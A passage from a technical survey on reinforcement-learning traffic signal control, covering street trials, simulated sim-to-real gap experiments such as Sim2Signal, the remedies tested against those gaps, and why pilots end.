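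### Tests that stopped short of the street

Several projects modeled real cities or used real equipment but did not control real traffic. MARLIN, a system from the University of Toronto, lets neighboring signals learn to coordinate. El-Tantawy and Abdulhai (2014) listed field testing in Burlington, Ontario, as part of the project, with the manufacturer Peek as a partner. *Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation* describes a laboratory test in which researchers connected a real Peek controller to a simulation of a congested Burlington intersection. No results from live traffic there appear to have followed.

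A hardware-in-the-loop test like this can show whether the controller accepts the policy's commands and how quickly it acts on them. It can't reveal a broken detector or unexpected driving, because the detectors and vehicles exist only in the simulator.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with Econolite, a supplier of traffic management systems, on using RL to coordinate signals and reroute traffic. The Transportation Research Board lists the $200,000 project as completed. Chen and colleagues work at the same university, so their 2022 statement suggests the project had not led to a street trial by then.

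KIVI planned to test new controls in Ingolstadt's live traffic. Its researchers developed an RL controller for the city's network, but the final report gives no results for it from real streets. In November 2025, *KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung* (Eckel, 2025) still presented the work in simulation and described a real-world test as realistic in the near future.

Some other road systems run on real roads but don't count as trials of RL signal control. In San Anselmo, California, an AI controller has run the signals at a busy junction since August 2025. It simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and chooses the best timing from a set of allowed plans. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30% less time spent at the junction. This method is closer to MPC than to a learned policy, and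 the department does not describe it as RL. The variable speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville do use RL, but they control speed signs rather than traffic signals.

### What the roadside controller does with a request

A learned policy changes the lights only by sending requests to the signal controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet. The controller enforces minimum green and clearance times before it gives green to a conflicting movement. Cabinets commonly contain a separate monitor that checks the lamp circuits and takes the signals out of normal operation if two conflicting greens appear.

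Suppose the main road's signal turned green 4 seconds ago. Its minimum green is 10 seconds, followed by 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of red clearance. If the policy requests green for the side street now, the side street gets it 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 seconds later. A policy that acts every 5 seconds sends two more requests before then. If its simulator switched the lights immediately, the policy trained on side-street queues that started moving 12 seconds too early.

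Research simulators often include only some of these rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Zhang and Walton, 2021) used simulated signals with a 6-second minimum green and a 3-second amber. The policies could extend any green indefinitely, and in the most flexible version they could switch between phases in any order. A real controller with a maximum green or a fixed phase order would block some of those actions.

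The teams that worked with real controllers dealt with these limits in different ways. In Richardson, the software requested greens through virtual detectors. The city's controllers give green to a movement when a vehicle is waiting for it and none is waiting elsewhere, so the software marked the chosen movement's virtual detector as occupied and all the others as empty. The controller then responded as it would to a real car, with all its usual safety checks.

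In Ingolstadt, the RL policy can change only the times within a signal program at which the signal controller may switch phases. This keeps the existing phase sequence and the green waves that let drivers pass several junctions without stopping. The policy has fewer options, but the signal controller can carry out all of them.

Lemgo's engineers added a safety layer that enforces the legal and traffic rules, and used action masking to remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy gives the side street a probability of 0.6, the main road 0.3 and a turning lane 0.1. If the minimum green time rules out the side street, the mask removes it and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. When the mask is used in training, the policy learns to choose among allowed actions. If a filter instead corrects the action after the policy has chosen it, the policy may keep choosing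 an action that is never carried out.

Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, describes a second use for the mask. Some switching patterns reduced travel time but were undesirable for what Müller calls psychological reasons. Because these reasons were hard to express in the reward, the team used the mask to prohibit the patterns. This is a practical fix for a misspecified reward, provided that someone notices the unwanted behavior first.

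### Three learned thresholds in Richardson

Only a small part of DALI, the system described in *Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing* (Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, 2020), learns. A program at each junction, called an agent, sends neighboring agents information about the vehicles heading their way. Each agent adds up the expected delay for all vehicles under each possible timing plan and runs the plan with the smallest total, a procedure that involves no learning.

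RL sets three parameters for handling congestion at a junction: *a*, *d* and *g*. If the flow of traffic in a phase stays above *a* for a time *d*, the agent evaluates giving that phase more green and queries its neighbors about how the extra traffic would affect them. They query their own neighbors in turn, until the effect falls below *g*.

DALI reduced the average delay at each junction from 27.94 to 16.73 seconds per vehicle, or 40.12%. It is hard to attribute much of this to RL. The reductions were large at night and on weekends, when traffic was light and the congestion thresholds should rarely have mattered. The team credits the agents' forecasts for those reductions, because they let a signal turn green before a car arrived. In weekday peaks, when the thresholds should matter most, delay fell from 43.2 to 24.4 seconds. But the trial did not test DALI with fixed thresholds, so it can't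 show how much the learning contributed.

The baseline was the city's ordinary control system, based on the Australian program SCATS, which adjusts timings by a few seconds per cycle. The team collected 260 hours of data with DALI, then 260 hours with the baseline, so a change in traffic between the two periods could have affected the result.

The mix of days also differed, with weekends making up 45% of DALI's hours but only 27% of the old system's. Suppose both controllers cause 30 seconds of delay on weekdays and 20 on weekends. If every hour counts equally, DALI's average would be 25.5 seconds and the old system's 27.3, so DALI would appear to reduce delay by 7% even though the controllers perform identically. The mix therefore can't explain most of the 40%, and the large reduction in weekday peaks supports this.

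Heavy rain may also have biased the comparison. DALI returned control to the old system during heavy rain, and the published totals count only the hours when DALI was in control. If the team excluded hours of heavy rain from DALI's totals but not from the old system's, the comparison favors DALI.

Torabi and colleagues miscalculate the estimated financial saving. They multiply three junctions by 725 vehicles an hour, $0.10 per vehicle and 260 hours, and report $65,550, but the product is $56,550.

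Getting permission for the trial took two years. Traffic engineers had to approve the algorithms, and the team built a simulated copy of the city's whole signal network for the transportation director. They also tested a hybrid version that combined the simulation with real controllers and live data, and presented the results to the city council. The street still revealed problems:

| Problem | Effect | Response |
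|---|---|---|
| Controllers' clocks disagreed | Agents forecast arrival times wrongly | Shared time server |
| Loop detectors froze or changed at random | False vehicle data | Estimates from past data and prediction models |
| Agent lost its link to the controller | One phase got maximum green, the others minimum | Handback after two minutes |
| Roadworks changed a junction's layout | Agent's description of the junction was out of date | Team redefined the junction |
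| Heavy rain | Slow links and unreliable detectors | Handback when replies took longer than 300 milliseconds |

The lost link shows how a safe failure can still harm traffic. The last virtual detector that the agent had marked as occupied stayed that way, so the controller kept giving maximum green to a car that did not exist. The controller was working correctly and broke no safety rule.

Most of these were integration faults. The roadworks are better described as distribution shift, because the junction had changed. The clock error also shows a limit of testing with real equipment. The team had assumed in simulation that all agents used the same time, and discovered the mismatch only after deployment.

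The agents identified failed detectors and lost links, and a supervising program alerted engineers to unusual conditions. The team ran the agents on laboratory computers instead of in the roadside cabinets to make them easier to monitor and correct. The team doesn't report how often control returned to the old system. Afterward, Richardson began a year-long upgrade of its detectors and communications to prepare for more DALI junctions, so the trial did not end in a rollback at that point.

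### One junction instead of ten in Lemgo

The Lemgo project planned to control a street with ten signals but managed only one. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) attributes this to the amount of work needed to upgrade the equipment. The controller needed cameras and radar on the signal masts and a computer in a cabinet at the junction. The mast foundations left no way to run permanent cables, so the engineers used wireless links. The 60 GHz link had outages, but a 5 GHz link was more stable.

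The policy learned in a simulation of the junction, which Müller notes could differ from reality in driving behavior, vehicle characteristics, traffic volume, the shape of the junction and sensor noise. The team studied two remedies. Domain randomization varies such conditions during training, so that the policy can't rely on one exact version of the simulator. Meta-learning trains a policy to adapt quickly to new conditions. Müller's doctoral thesis, *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also covers this work.

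The team compared the learned policy with conventional control nine times on the street. Each comparison lasted one to several hours in medium or heavy traffic, and the team chose periods with very similar traffic volumes. Travel time was about 10% shorter on average with RL.

The cameras covered only part of each approach. A controller could appear to reduce travel time in that part while a queue grew farther back, so the team also checked Google's vehicle data for 300 meters in each direction. Travel times were shorter there too. Neither the Texas city's 40% figure nor VivaCity's figures have a similarly useful independent check.

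The result is still uncertain. Müller gives an average but no spread, so the nine comparisons might range from 8% to 12%, or from a loss to a large gain. None of them covered light traffic. Selecting periods by traffic volume removes one source of bias, but weather, roadworks or an unusual number of trucks could still have affected individual comparisons.

The figures also don't measure the sim-to-real gap. Fraunhofer reports a 15–20% reduction in noise and pollutants and up to 20% fewer stops, all in simulation, but the street result is for travel time, so the two can't be compared. The nine comparisons tested RL only against the old control, so they don't show whether domain randomization or meta-learning helped.

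The project ended on schedule in August 2022 after 30 months, and the road authority let the institute keep using the junction for research. The next project, which ran from June 2024 to December 2025, returned to simulation. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* describes an RL controller for linked junctions in Bremerhaven and a plan to evaluate it in a simulated street. This is a slower path to wider use than originally intended, but not a rollback.

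### Large savings in Manchester, none for drivers in Cambridge

The only detailed source for the Greater Manchester results is VivaCity, the company that developed the controller. In a 2021 article for Highways News, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, VivaCity explains that the policy learns in a microscopic simulation calibrated with data from the company's cameras. The cameras also supply the policy's live readings on the street. After controlling three junctions separately, VivaCity used a single policy to coordinate five on a busy corridor at the border of Manchester and Salford.

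At first, staff had to watch the system constantly. The company then developed alerts for faults and poor performance, and adjusted them until it was willing to leave one junction unmonitored from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. It ran an A/B test there, comparing its policy with another form of control, and reported 30% shorter journeys on "key routes" as an early result.

VivaCity doesn't report how many days this result covers or give figures for the other routes. A policy can help a busy route by making traffic on other routes wait. For example, if all journeys originally took equally long, and 60% of drivers used the key routes and saved 30% while the other 40% took 20% longer, the average saving would be 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10%.

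Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public partner in the later Cambridge trial, reports a 23% reduction in journey times at one Salford junction in 2021, after trials at 15 junctions over four years. VivaCity also attributes the 23% to a single junction. Neither organization explains how this figure relates to the earlier 30%.

The Cambridge trial had a stronger baseline. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) describes a 12-month pilot with an option for another year. One site was a junction controlled by MOVA, a British program that uses loop detectors to decide when to end or extend a green light. The other was an area controlled by SCOOT, which coordinates several junctions from a central computer.

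The policy managed vehicle congestion as well as MOVA, but no better. VivaCity says outside evaluators compared the policy with a recently validated version of MOVA and found the company's cameras as accurate as induction loops by day and night. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports no comparison with SCOOT, so it is unclear whether the policy ever controlled the second site.

The difference between the two cities may come from how well engineers had tuned the old signals. According to VivaCity's own article, SCOOT's performance often declines by up to 30% over time because recalibration is manual and expensive. If that decline lengthened a 100-second journey to 130 seconds, recalibration alone would save 30 of the 130 seconds, or 23%. This doesn't prove that the Manchester saving came from replacing poorly tuned signals, because the junctions differ and the company does not say when engineers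 had last recalibrated the signals there.

Simulation results also depend on how well the existing controller suits the junction. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues tested RL against MOVA in three simulated settings. At a simple junction where MOVA was highly optimized, the best RL policy caused 22% less delay than MOVA, while another version of the algorithm caused 4% more. At a more complex junction, the best policy cut delay by about half. City officials who see only the second result might expect far more from RL than Cambridge got.

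VivaCity reasonably argues that matching a freshly tuned program could still be valuable if RL maintains that performance for years without recalibration. Testing this claim would require a trial long enough for traffic patterns to change, with both controllers receiving only routine maintenance.

### The same obstacles without learning

Many of the difficulties in Richardson and Lemgo would affect any new controller. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of model predictive control (MPC) at four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The trial ran for two hours around midday on four days in June 2021. Every few minutes, the controller estimated how many vehicles were on each approach and recalculated how to divide the green time.

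Missing detector data was one obstacle. Each junction had a fish-eye camera that gave a clear view only near the junction, but the best evidence of congestion was farther back. The team therefore used the camera at one junction to monitor traffic heading for the next. They placed several virtual detectors in each lane and chose the ones whose readings showed a clear relationship between traffic volume and density. Where no camera gave good data, they used a constant based on past traffic, which can't reflect an unexpected queue, whether the controller uses a learned policy or calculates a plan.

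The team also had to plan for unreliable connections. The city upgraded the controllers' software, and the manufacturer, Siemens, supplied a server to pass commands to them. Another program checked that each new timing was valid before sending it. These precautions resemble those in Richardson, where a lost connection could leave a signal stuck with a bad request.

City engineers joined the researchers online 15 minutes before every session, and together they switched the signal controllers to a mode that accepts outside timings. They then watched the junctions on live cameras, including one on a highway off-ramp because the city did not want queues to reach the highway. The team restored the old timings as scheduled at the end of each session, and the researchers report no emergency that forced them to do so early. They say that running the reinforcement learning controller around the clock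 would need more work.

The results show how much a measured reduction in delay can depend on the data used. In hourly data from the navigation company TomTom, delay from noon to 1 p.m. was 8–30% lower than in the previous week and 17–32% lower than in the following one. More detailed vehicle data from another company gave reductions of 14–61% for the same four days and 45% overall, about twice the TomTom average. The two datasets may cover different vehicles and stretches of road. Lemgo's 10% and Richardson's 40% were also measured differently, so they can't be used to rank the controllers.

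The choice of objective also affected the result. Energy use from noon to 1 p.m. fell by only 1–5% because the program minimized delay without accounting for energy. The team planned to use RL with an energy-based reward in later work, but they would still have to choose the objective themselves.

### Pedestrians

The table compares the street trials, with Chattanooga as the example without learning.

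| Trial | Junctions | Baseline | Length | Reported result for vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | 3 | City's SCATS-based system | 260 hours per controller | 40% less delay |
| Lemgo | 1 | Conventional control | Nine comparisons of one to several hours | About 10% less travel time |
| Greater Manchester | 15 over four years | Existing control | Not reported for the savings | 23% less at one junction, 30% on key routes |
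| Cambridge | At least 1 | Recalibrated MOVA | 12 months planned | About the same |
| Chattanooga (MPC) | 4 | Weeks before and after | 8 hours | 8–32% less delay at midday |

None of these accounts gives a measured change in how long pedestrians waited. Richardson's loops detected only vehicles. In Lemgo, the reward did include pedestrians:

r = −(α₁ × vehicle travel time + α₂ × pedestrian travel time)

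The weights α₁ and α₂ determine how the policy trades one group's time against the other's. But the camera software at the real junction recognized only cars, trucks, buses and two-wheelers, and the published street result covers only vehicles, so we can't tell from it whether the policy treated pedestrians well.

Fraunhofer's KI4PED, a separate project, adjusts crossing times for pedestrians. Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* (2022) describes it alongside the Lemgo trial, and Fraunhofer (2026) reports that it has since been included in an international list of AI projects. It isn't clear whether its signals use RL.

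The Cambridge pilot came closest to measuring how long pedestrians wait. Its plan included average waiting times for pedestrians and cyclists, but Connecting Cambridgeshire later reported "significant benefits for active travel" without giving any waiting times. VivaCity's chief executive described the benefit as better detection, which allows pedestrians to be given priority, but detection shortens their wait only if the policy acts on it.

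Leaving pedestrians out of the measurements can reverse the result of a trial. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour each save 4 seconds, while 200 pedestrians each wait 25 seconds longer. With one person per vehicle, drivers save 4,000 seconds in total and pedestrians lose 5,000. Where crossings have push buttons, a city could record the time from the first press to the green signal under both controllers. This would miss people who arrive later or cross without pressing, but it would reveal a large increase in waiting without any new cameras.

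## Simulation experiments that create one mismatch at a time

Heavy rain in Richardson slowed the data links and made the detectors unreliable at the same time, so the trial could not show how much harm each fault did alone. In a simulator, researchers can rerun the same hour of traffic with only one fault added.

The largest experiment of this kind on traffic signals is Sim2Signal, which Al Rafi and colleagues released in September 2026. They trained policies in CityFlow and then ran them in an altered version of SUMO, which stood in for the real street. In 3,760 runs they tested 33 alterations and 18 remedies.

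James Ault and Guni Sharon published RESCO, an earlier benchmark, in 2021 so that researchers could compare algorithms on the same simulated junctions, including the Cologne and Ingolstadt networks that Sim2Signal reuses. RESCO runs on a single simulator and does not isolate the causes of a sim-to-real gap.

### The four gaps

At each step, the policy receives an observation *o* = h(s) of the true traffic state *s* and selects an action *a*. The equipment carries out *ã* = g(a), which may differ from *a*. The traffic then moves to a new state according to the transition function T, and the reward function R scores the result. Each gap in Sim2Signal changes one of these four functions.

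| Gap | What changes in SUMO | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (h) | Noisy readings, dead detectors, detectors that see only the last 10–100 meters before the stop line, or all of these together | 16 |
| Action (g) | Requests take effect 20–60 seconds late, or US signal rules block some of them | 9 |
| Transition (T) | Vehicles accelerate, brake and follow one another as they would with light loads, heavy loads, rain or snow | 4 |
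| Reward (R) | The city's real objective puts different weights on efficiency, emissions, fairness or safety | 4 |

These gaps only partly match the causes of failure used so far. A dead detector is an integration fault, but a short-range detector may be working as designed, in which case the error is the longer range used in the simulator. The action gap also covers cases like the Indiana house, where the heat pump delivered less heat than the controller had planned.

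The experiment uses ten road networks, with one to 16 signals each, from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Before adding any mismatch, the team adjusted the vehicle settings until a policy trained in CityFlow produced nearly the same average travel time in SUMO. The remaining differences in average travel time ranged from 0.3 to 19.3 seconds.

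For the first three gaps, the main measure is

Δ = average travel time in altered SUMO − average travel time in CityFlow

Δ includes the difference that remained after calibration. At the single Cologne junction, for example, a policy with mild sensor noise had a Δ of 13.7 seconds, but 13.3 seconds of that was there before the team added any noise. A Δ under about 20 seconds is therefore weak evidence of harm. Many of the gaps reported below are in the hundreds of seconds.

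### Which changes did the most harm

The team tested two RL algorithms, a deep Q-network and PressLight, which bases its reward on the difference between the queues before and after a junction. Each figure in the table is the median Δ for a policy with no remedy, taken over ten networks and four settings.

| Change | Deep Q-network | PressLight |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed actions | 466 s | 499 s |
| Short detection zone | 322 s | 61 s |
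| Combined sensor faults | 252 s | 155 s |
| Noisy sensors | 102 s | 57 s |
| Different driving | 76 s | 77 s |
| Dead detectors | 69 s | 90 s |

Delayed actions did the most harm to both algorithms. At the single junction in Bullhead City, a 20-second delay raised the deep Q-network's average travel time from 118 to 2,171 seconds. Only 112 vehicles got through in the hour, compared with 1,370 when the policy allowed for the delay.

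The ranking depends on how large the team made each change. The severity of a 60-second delay and a 10-meter detection zone can't be measured on a common scale, so the table can't show that delay is inherently worse. The delay settings represent countdown displays, which make the signal wait before a requested change takes effect.

Short detection zones hurt the deep Q-network far more than dead detectors did. At the single Tempe junction, travel time was 179 seconds with a 100-meter zone and 900 seconds with a 10-meter zone. A stopped car takes up 4.8 meters in the calibrated simulator, including the gap in front, so a 10-meter zone holds about two cars per lane. This is a likely reason for the slowdown, because the policy then can't distinguish a queue of three cars from a queue of 30.

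At the Bullhead City junction, even with a 100-meter detection zone, traffic under the deep Q-network came almost to a standstill, with an average travel time of 2,333 seconds. A fixed-time plan, which uses no detectors, averaged 183 seconds, but PressLight beat it with 131 seconds using the same detectors as the deep Q-network. The effect of the fault therefore depends on the policy.

The figures for dead detectors are also less certain than the table suggests. In the simulation, each detector fails at random with a probability of 5%, 20%, 50% or 70%, and a failed detector reads zero for the whole hour. These rates have some basis in practice, since Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter sent no data. But the team made only one random draw per setting. In the three-signal Cologne network, PressLight's gap was 384 seconds at the 5% failure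 rate and 42 seconds at the 20% rate. More failures are unlikely to help, so the difference probably depended largely on which detectors happened to fail.

Changes in driving behavior caused smaller gaps, and some of the added delay would affect any controller. In the snow setting, vehicles accelerate at 0.5 meters per second squared instead of 2.6, so a car takes about 14 seconds rather than six to cover its first 50 meters. At the single Cologne junction, snow raised travel time in SUMO from 55 to 304 seconds under the deep Q-network. It also raised travel time from 114 to 290 seconds under the fixed-time plan, which was not trained in a simulator. Separating the unavoidable delay from the delay caused by training on the wrong traffic would have required training another policy in the snow setting.

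Signal rules usually did less harm than delay, but in some cases the harm was severe. The team tested them only in Tempe and Bullhead City, where it had real US signal plans. When the policy requested a forbidden change, the simulated controller dropped the request and kept the current green. At the single Tempe junction, the gap was 16 seconds with rules that only set minimum and maximum green times, and up to 864 seconds with rules that also blocked about 43% of the possible changes. A policy that keeps requesting a forbidden phase can leave traffic on the other roads waiting, much like the stuck request in Richardson.

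### Measuring the cost of a wrong objective

Travel time can't measure a reward gap, because the city may want something other than short journeys. Sim2Signal instead uses regret:

regret = true score of the oracle − true score of the policy

The oracle is a policy trained directly in SUMO on the city's true objective. In the emissions setting, that objective weights carbon dioxide four times as heavily as queues. CityFlow has no emissions model, so a policy trained there never receives a penalty for carbon dioxide.

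Al Rafi and colleagues found positive regret for every network and setting. This suggests that a difference in objectives always worsens performance somewhat, but the comparison favors the oracle. The oracle trained for 200 simulated hours in the same simulator used for testing, and the team kept its best-scoring version. It might have outperformed a policy from CityFlow even if both had trained on the same objective. Regret also grows with network size, so it can't be ranked against the travel-time gaps.

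The researchers made a reward error of their own while designing the fairness setting. Their fairness cost is the largest difference in the number of vehicles served between any two approaches that have vehicles waiting:

cost = max |Cᵢ − Cⱼ|

Suppose three approaches have served 300, 280 and 120 vehicles, which gives a penalty of 180. In gridlock they might have served only five, five and four, and the penalty would be 1. A gridlocked policy did score better than a fair one under the first version of the objective. The team fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time, which is far higher in gridlock.

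### Four requests still waiting

A hypothetical junction shows why delay is so harmful and why more training may not help. The policy makes a decision every 10 seconds, but each request takes effect 40 seconds later, so four earlier requests are always pending. The queue grows by 0.25 vehicles per second on red and shrinks by 0.5 per second on green, so it can lose 20 vehicles before a new request takes effect.

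There are now 24 cars on the side street and 15 on the main road. The policy should give the green to whichever queue will be longer in 40 seconds. The table, which ignores yellow time, shows two possible sets of pending requests.

| Pending requests | Side street in 40 s | Main road in 40 s | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street green for all 40 s | 24 − 20 = 4 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Main road |
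| Side street green for 20 s, then main road for 20 s | 24 − 10 + 5 = 19 | 15 + 5 − 10 = 10 | Side street |

The two cases have the same current queues but require opposite choices. A policy that receives only the current queues has to make the same choice in both, so it will be wrong in one however long it trains.

Sim2Signal tested two remedies for the delay. Oblivious-Q trained with the delay but still acted on the current observation. Delayed-Q learned a model of the traffic and used it to predict the effects of pending requests before choosing the next one. The deep Q-network's median gap fell from 466 seconds with no remedy to 350 with Oblivious-Q and 60 with Delayed-Q. PRLight, which predicts future traffic in a single step, also removed most of the gap.

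Both predictive methods assumed a delay of 20 seconds, yet they helped even when the real delay was 60, perhaps because inaccurate predictions can still lead to the right choice. At the invented junction, a policy that assumes a 20-second delay counts only its last two requests. It predicts 14 cars on the side street and 20 on the main road in the first case, and 29 and five in the second. All four numbers are wrong, but the policy still chooses correctly in both cases.

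Prediction helped little at the single Hangzhou junction, where Delayed-Q reduced the deep Q-network's gap for a 20-second delay only from 243 to 213 seconds.

### Estimating the change or training for variety

Delayed-Q estimates the quantity that the delay has changed. Al Rafi and colleagues found that such methods tended to recover the most performance for other gaps too. For sensor faults, reconstruction left the smallest median gap. In this method, a neural network estimates the clean reading and passes it to the policy. Four other methods compressed the readings into a summary meant to stay the same whether or not the sensors were faulty. They recovered less performance, perhaps because the summary also lost details that the policy needed.

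The Lemgo team also studied *domain randomization*, which varies the training conditions instead. For sensor faults, each training episode had a random detection zone (1 to 100 meters), noise level and failure rate (10–30%). The policy doesn't receive these values, so it has to learn one set of responses that works reasonably well for all of them.

That compromise can make a policy much better or much worse. With a 100-meter detection zone at the Bullhead City junction, randomization cut travel time under the deep Q-network from 2,333 to 139 seconds. At the single Ingolstadt junction, the original policy worked well with the same detectors, and travel time was 36 seconds. Under the randomized policy, which had trained for much worse sensors, travel time was 154 seconds and the junction served only 1,146 vehicles instead of 1,703.

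Estimation tends to work better than randomization, but there are many exceptions. With PressLight, randomization gave the best results for all four combinations of sensor faults on both 16-signal networks. When driving behavior differed, it recovered about as much performance as a method that estimated the new driving parameters from SUMO data.

*Grounded action transformation* corrects for simulator errors by replacing actions during training. One model learns from real data what happens after each action, and another finds the simulated action that would produce the same result. If ten seconds of green clears five cars in the simulator but only three in snow, the method looks for a simulated action that clears three.

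A signal has only a few phases to choose from, so there may be no such action. This could explain why the basic method recovered almost nothing when driving changed. With heavily loaded vehicles on the three-signal Cologne network, the basic method raised the deep Q-network's gap from 183 to 340 seconds. A version that also uses information from neighboring junctions reduced the gap to 61 seconds.

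The method and domain randomization both worked much better for blocked phase changes. Adding a shield, which replaces a forbidden request with the policy's highest-ranked allowed one, improved both further. At the Tempe junction with the 864-second gap, all three shielded methods reduced it to under 20 seconds. The Lemgo team's mask works similarly, but Sim2Signal applies its shield only after training.

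### Remedies that made things worse

The remedies most clearly did harm when detectors failed. When each detector at the Tempe junction had a 50% chance of failing, the original deep Q-network had a gap of 12 seconds. The best of the six remedies raised it to 90 seconds, reconstruction to 125, and domain randomization to 342.

The original policy had lost very little, so the remedies had little to recover and retraining could easily do harm. The remedies had also been trained with failure rates of at most 30%. Reconstruction is also harder when detectors are dead. A noisy reading still contains some information about the true number of cars, but a dead detector reads zero, which the network can't distinguish from an empty lane without other evidence.

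For the reward gap, only one of three methods improved on the original policy. It ran short test policies in SUMO, compared their total scores, and used regression to estimate the weights in the city's objective. It also kept the original policy as a candidate and installed it if nothing scored better, so it could never do worse. The other two methods had no such fallback and did worse than the original policy. Keeping the old policy as a fallback is a simple precaution that any team could copy.

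The test procedure favored most of the remedies. They could use up to 100 hours of simulated street traffic, and their reported scores for the first three gaps are averages of the five versions that did best in SUMO, while the original policy was tested only once. A city could not try dozens of versions on its drivers and report the best five, so the improvements are probably overstated. The remedies' failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this advantage.

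### Traffic patterns missing from training

Sim2Signal keeps traffic demand the same in both simulators, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (March 2026) changes it. Its policy controls an invented four-way junction in SUMO, with default driving settings and no calibration to a real place.

The signal rules are more realistic than in many simulation studies. The policy chooses among eight pairs of compatible phases, and a mask removes any pair that the minimum green or clearance times forbid. It makes a decision only when a change is possible. Training therefore already includes the rules that caused trouble for Sim2Signal's policies in Tempe. The reward is

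r = −Σ(delay of each vehicle / 300 seconds)

The researchers changed the total volume of traffic and the pattern of trips through the junction, which can vary independently. Two hours may each bring 2,000 vehicles, but if 10% turn left in one and 40% in the other, the signal needs to divide its green time differently.

RL reduced average delay by 11–32%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with an optimized actuated signal. A policy trained on one trip pattern worked well on similar new patterns but less well on very different ones. A policy trained on varied patterns beat the actuated signal even on patterns very unlike those in training.

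Varying the training conditions helped more reliably here than in Sim2Signal, perhaps because of what the policy can observe. It receives the number of vehicles in every lane, so it can recognize heavy left-turn traffic and respond to it, but it can't recognize a dead detector as easily. Developers may therefore gain more from varying conditions that the policy can measure than from varying faults that hide traffic from it. The two studies used different algorithms and junctions, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

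### Adding real hardware one part at a time

Researchers can also isolate causes in a physical test by replacing the simulator in stages. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a platform for this from parts costing less than $400, not counting the computers. A deep Q-network uses it to play the video game Breakout, moving a paddle to bounce a ball, rather than to control traffic or a building.

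In the ordinary simulation, the network receives the image directly from the game, which pauses until the network makes its next move. In the second setup, the network receives camera images of the screen, but the game still pauses between moves. In the third, the game runs continuously on another computer, and the network plays through an emulated keyboard. Each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, or about seven frames.

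The researchers converted the scores to a human scale:

human-normalized score = (agent − random play) / (average human − random play)

Random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

| Where the network trained | Where it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.6 |
| Simulation | Camera, game waits | 0.006 |
| Simulation | Camera and keyboard, continuous game | 0.02 |
| Camera, game waits | Same setup | 0.65 |
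| Camera and keyboard, continuous game | Same setup | 0.49 |

The camera alone lowered the simulator-trained network's score almost to that of random play, so continuous play could not lower it much further. The camera's pictures were slightly blurred, distorted and darker, which would hardly bother a human player. Zhou and colleagues describe the overall loss as 1,160%, measured against human performance. Relative to its own score in simulation, the network lost 99.8%.

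Training on the real equipment worked better but took 19 days, compared with about seven hours in simulation. The resulting score of 0.49 was also far below the 11.6 that the simulation-trained network achieved in simulation, so the hardware made both learning and transfer harder.

A network that reads raw images may be much more sensitive to small visual changes than one that receives a list of queue lengths, so the size of this loss can't be used to predict the loss in traffic signals. The staged method could still be useful there. Engineers could first feed readings from the real cameras to a policy that controls a simulated signal, then add the real signal controller, and measure the loss at each stage.

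### Comparing these results with field reports

Several of Sim2Signal's faults closely resemble problems on real streets. Richardson's team substituted estimates for the readings of frozen loop detectors, which is a form of reconstruction, and Chattanooga's cameras had a short detection zone. These cases are evidence that the faults are realistic, but neither trial measured how much delay the fault caused.

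Effect sizes are harder to compare. Richardson's 40% reduction is relative to an old controller on the same streets, while a Sim2Signal gap is the difference between one policy's results in two simulators. To measure a similar gap at a real junction, a team would have to record a day's traffic, run the policy on the same traffic in its simulator, and subtract one travel time from the other. None of the street trials reports such a gap. Regret would be even harder to measure, because it would require training an oracle on live traffic.

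Sim2Signal also leaves out pedestrians and adds only one type of gap at a time, apart from the combined sensor faults. Each result comes from a single training run, and the ranges in the tables show variation among saved versions from that run. The broad patterns across many networks are more trustworthy than the result for any one junction. Agreement between the two algorithms also adds confidence in the results, since their travel-time gaps after the best remedy were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases.

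The number of pending actions is roughly the delay divided by the time between decisions, so it can be compared across very different systems. By this measure, Sim2Signal's policies had two to six actions pending. For the slow valves in the Madrid house, the ratio was less than 0.1, which fits the team's finding that the valve delay did not matter. But the heated floor responded much more slowly, and a policy that ignored heat already on its way could make the same mistake as the policy at the invented junction.

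## Why trials end and ordinary control returns

A simulation can measure how much harm a fault does, but it can't show whether an owner would switch the controller off because of it. The public record is too thin to show whether owners have rolled back many RL pilots. Most pilots were small and few have made news since, but that doesn't mean their owners rolled them back.

### One pause and no known rollback

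The table covers 16 RL projects that controlled real equipment: eight in buildings, four in data centers and four on streets. The two chiller plants count as one project, and a project can appear in more than one row. The group only partly overlaps with the 16 RL papers in Khabbazi and colleagues' review.

| Event | Projects | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled end | 1 | Lemgo |
| Temporary handback | 4 | Swiss office, Indiana house, chiller plants, Richardson |
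| Pause | 1 | One of the chiller plants |
| Rollback | 0 | |
| Move from pilot to wider use | 2 | Google's and Meta's data centers |

Only the Indiana team counted its interruptions, and it reported five. The reported causes of a return to ordinary control were mostly lost connections, bad data and, in Richardson, heavy rain. In Berkeley, a safety rule took over the water setpoint on a hot day, but the table omits this case because the policy kept control of its other setting.

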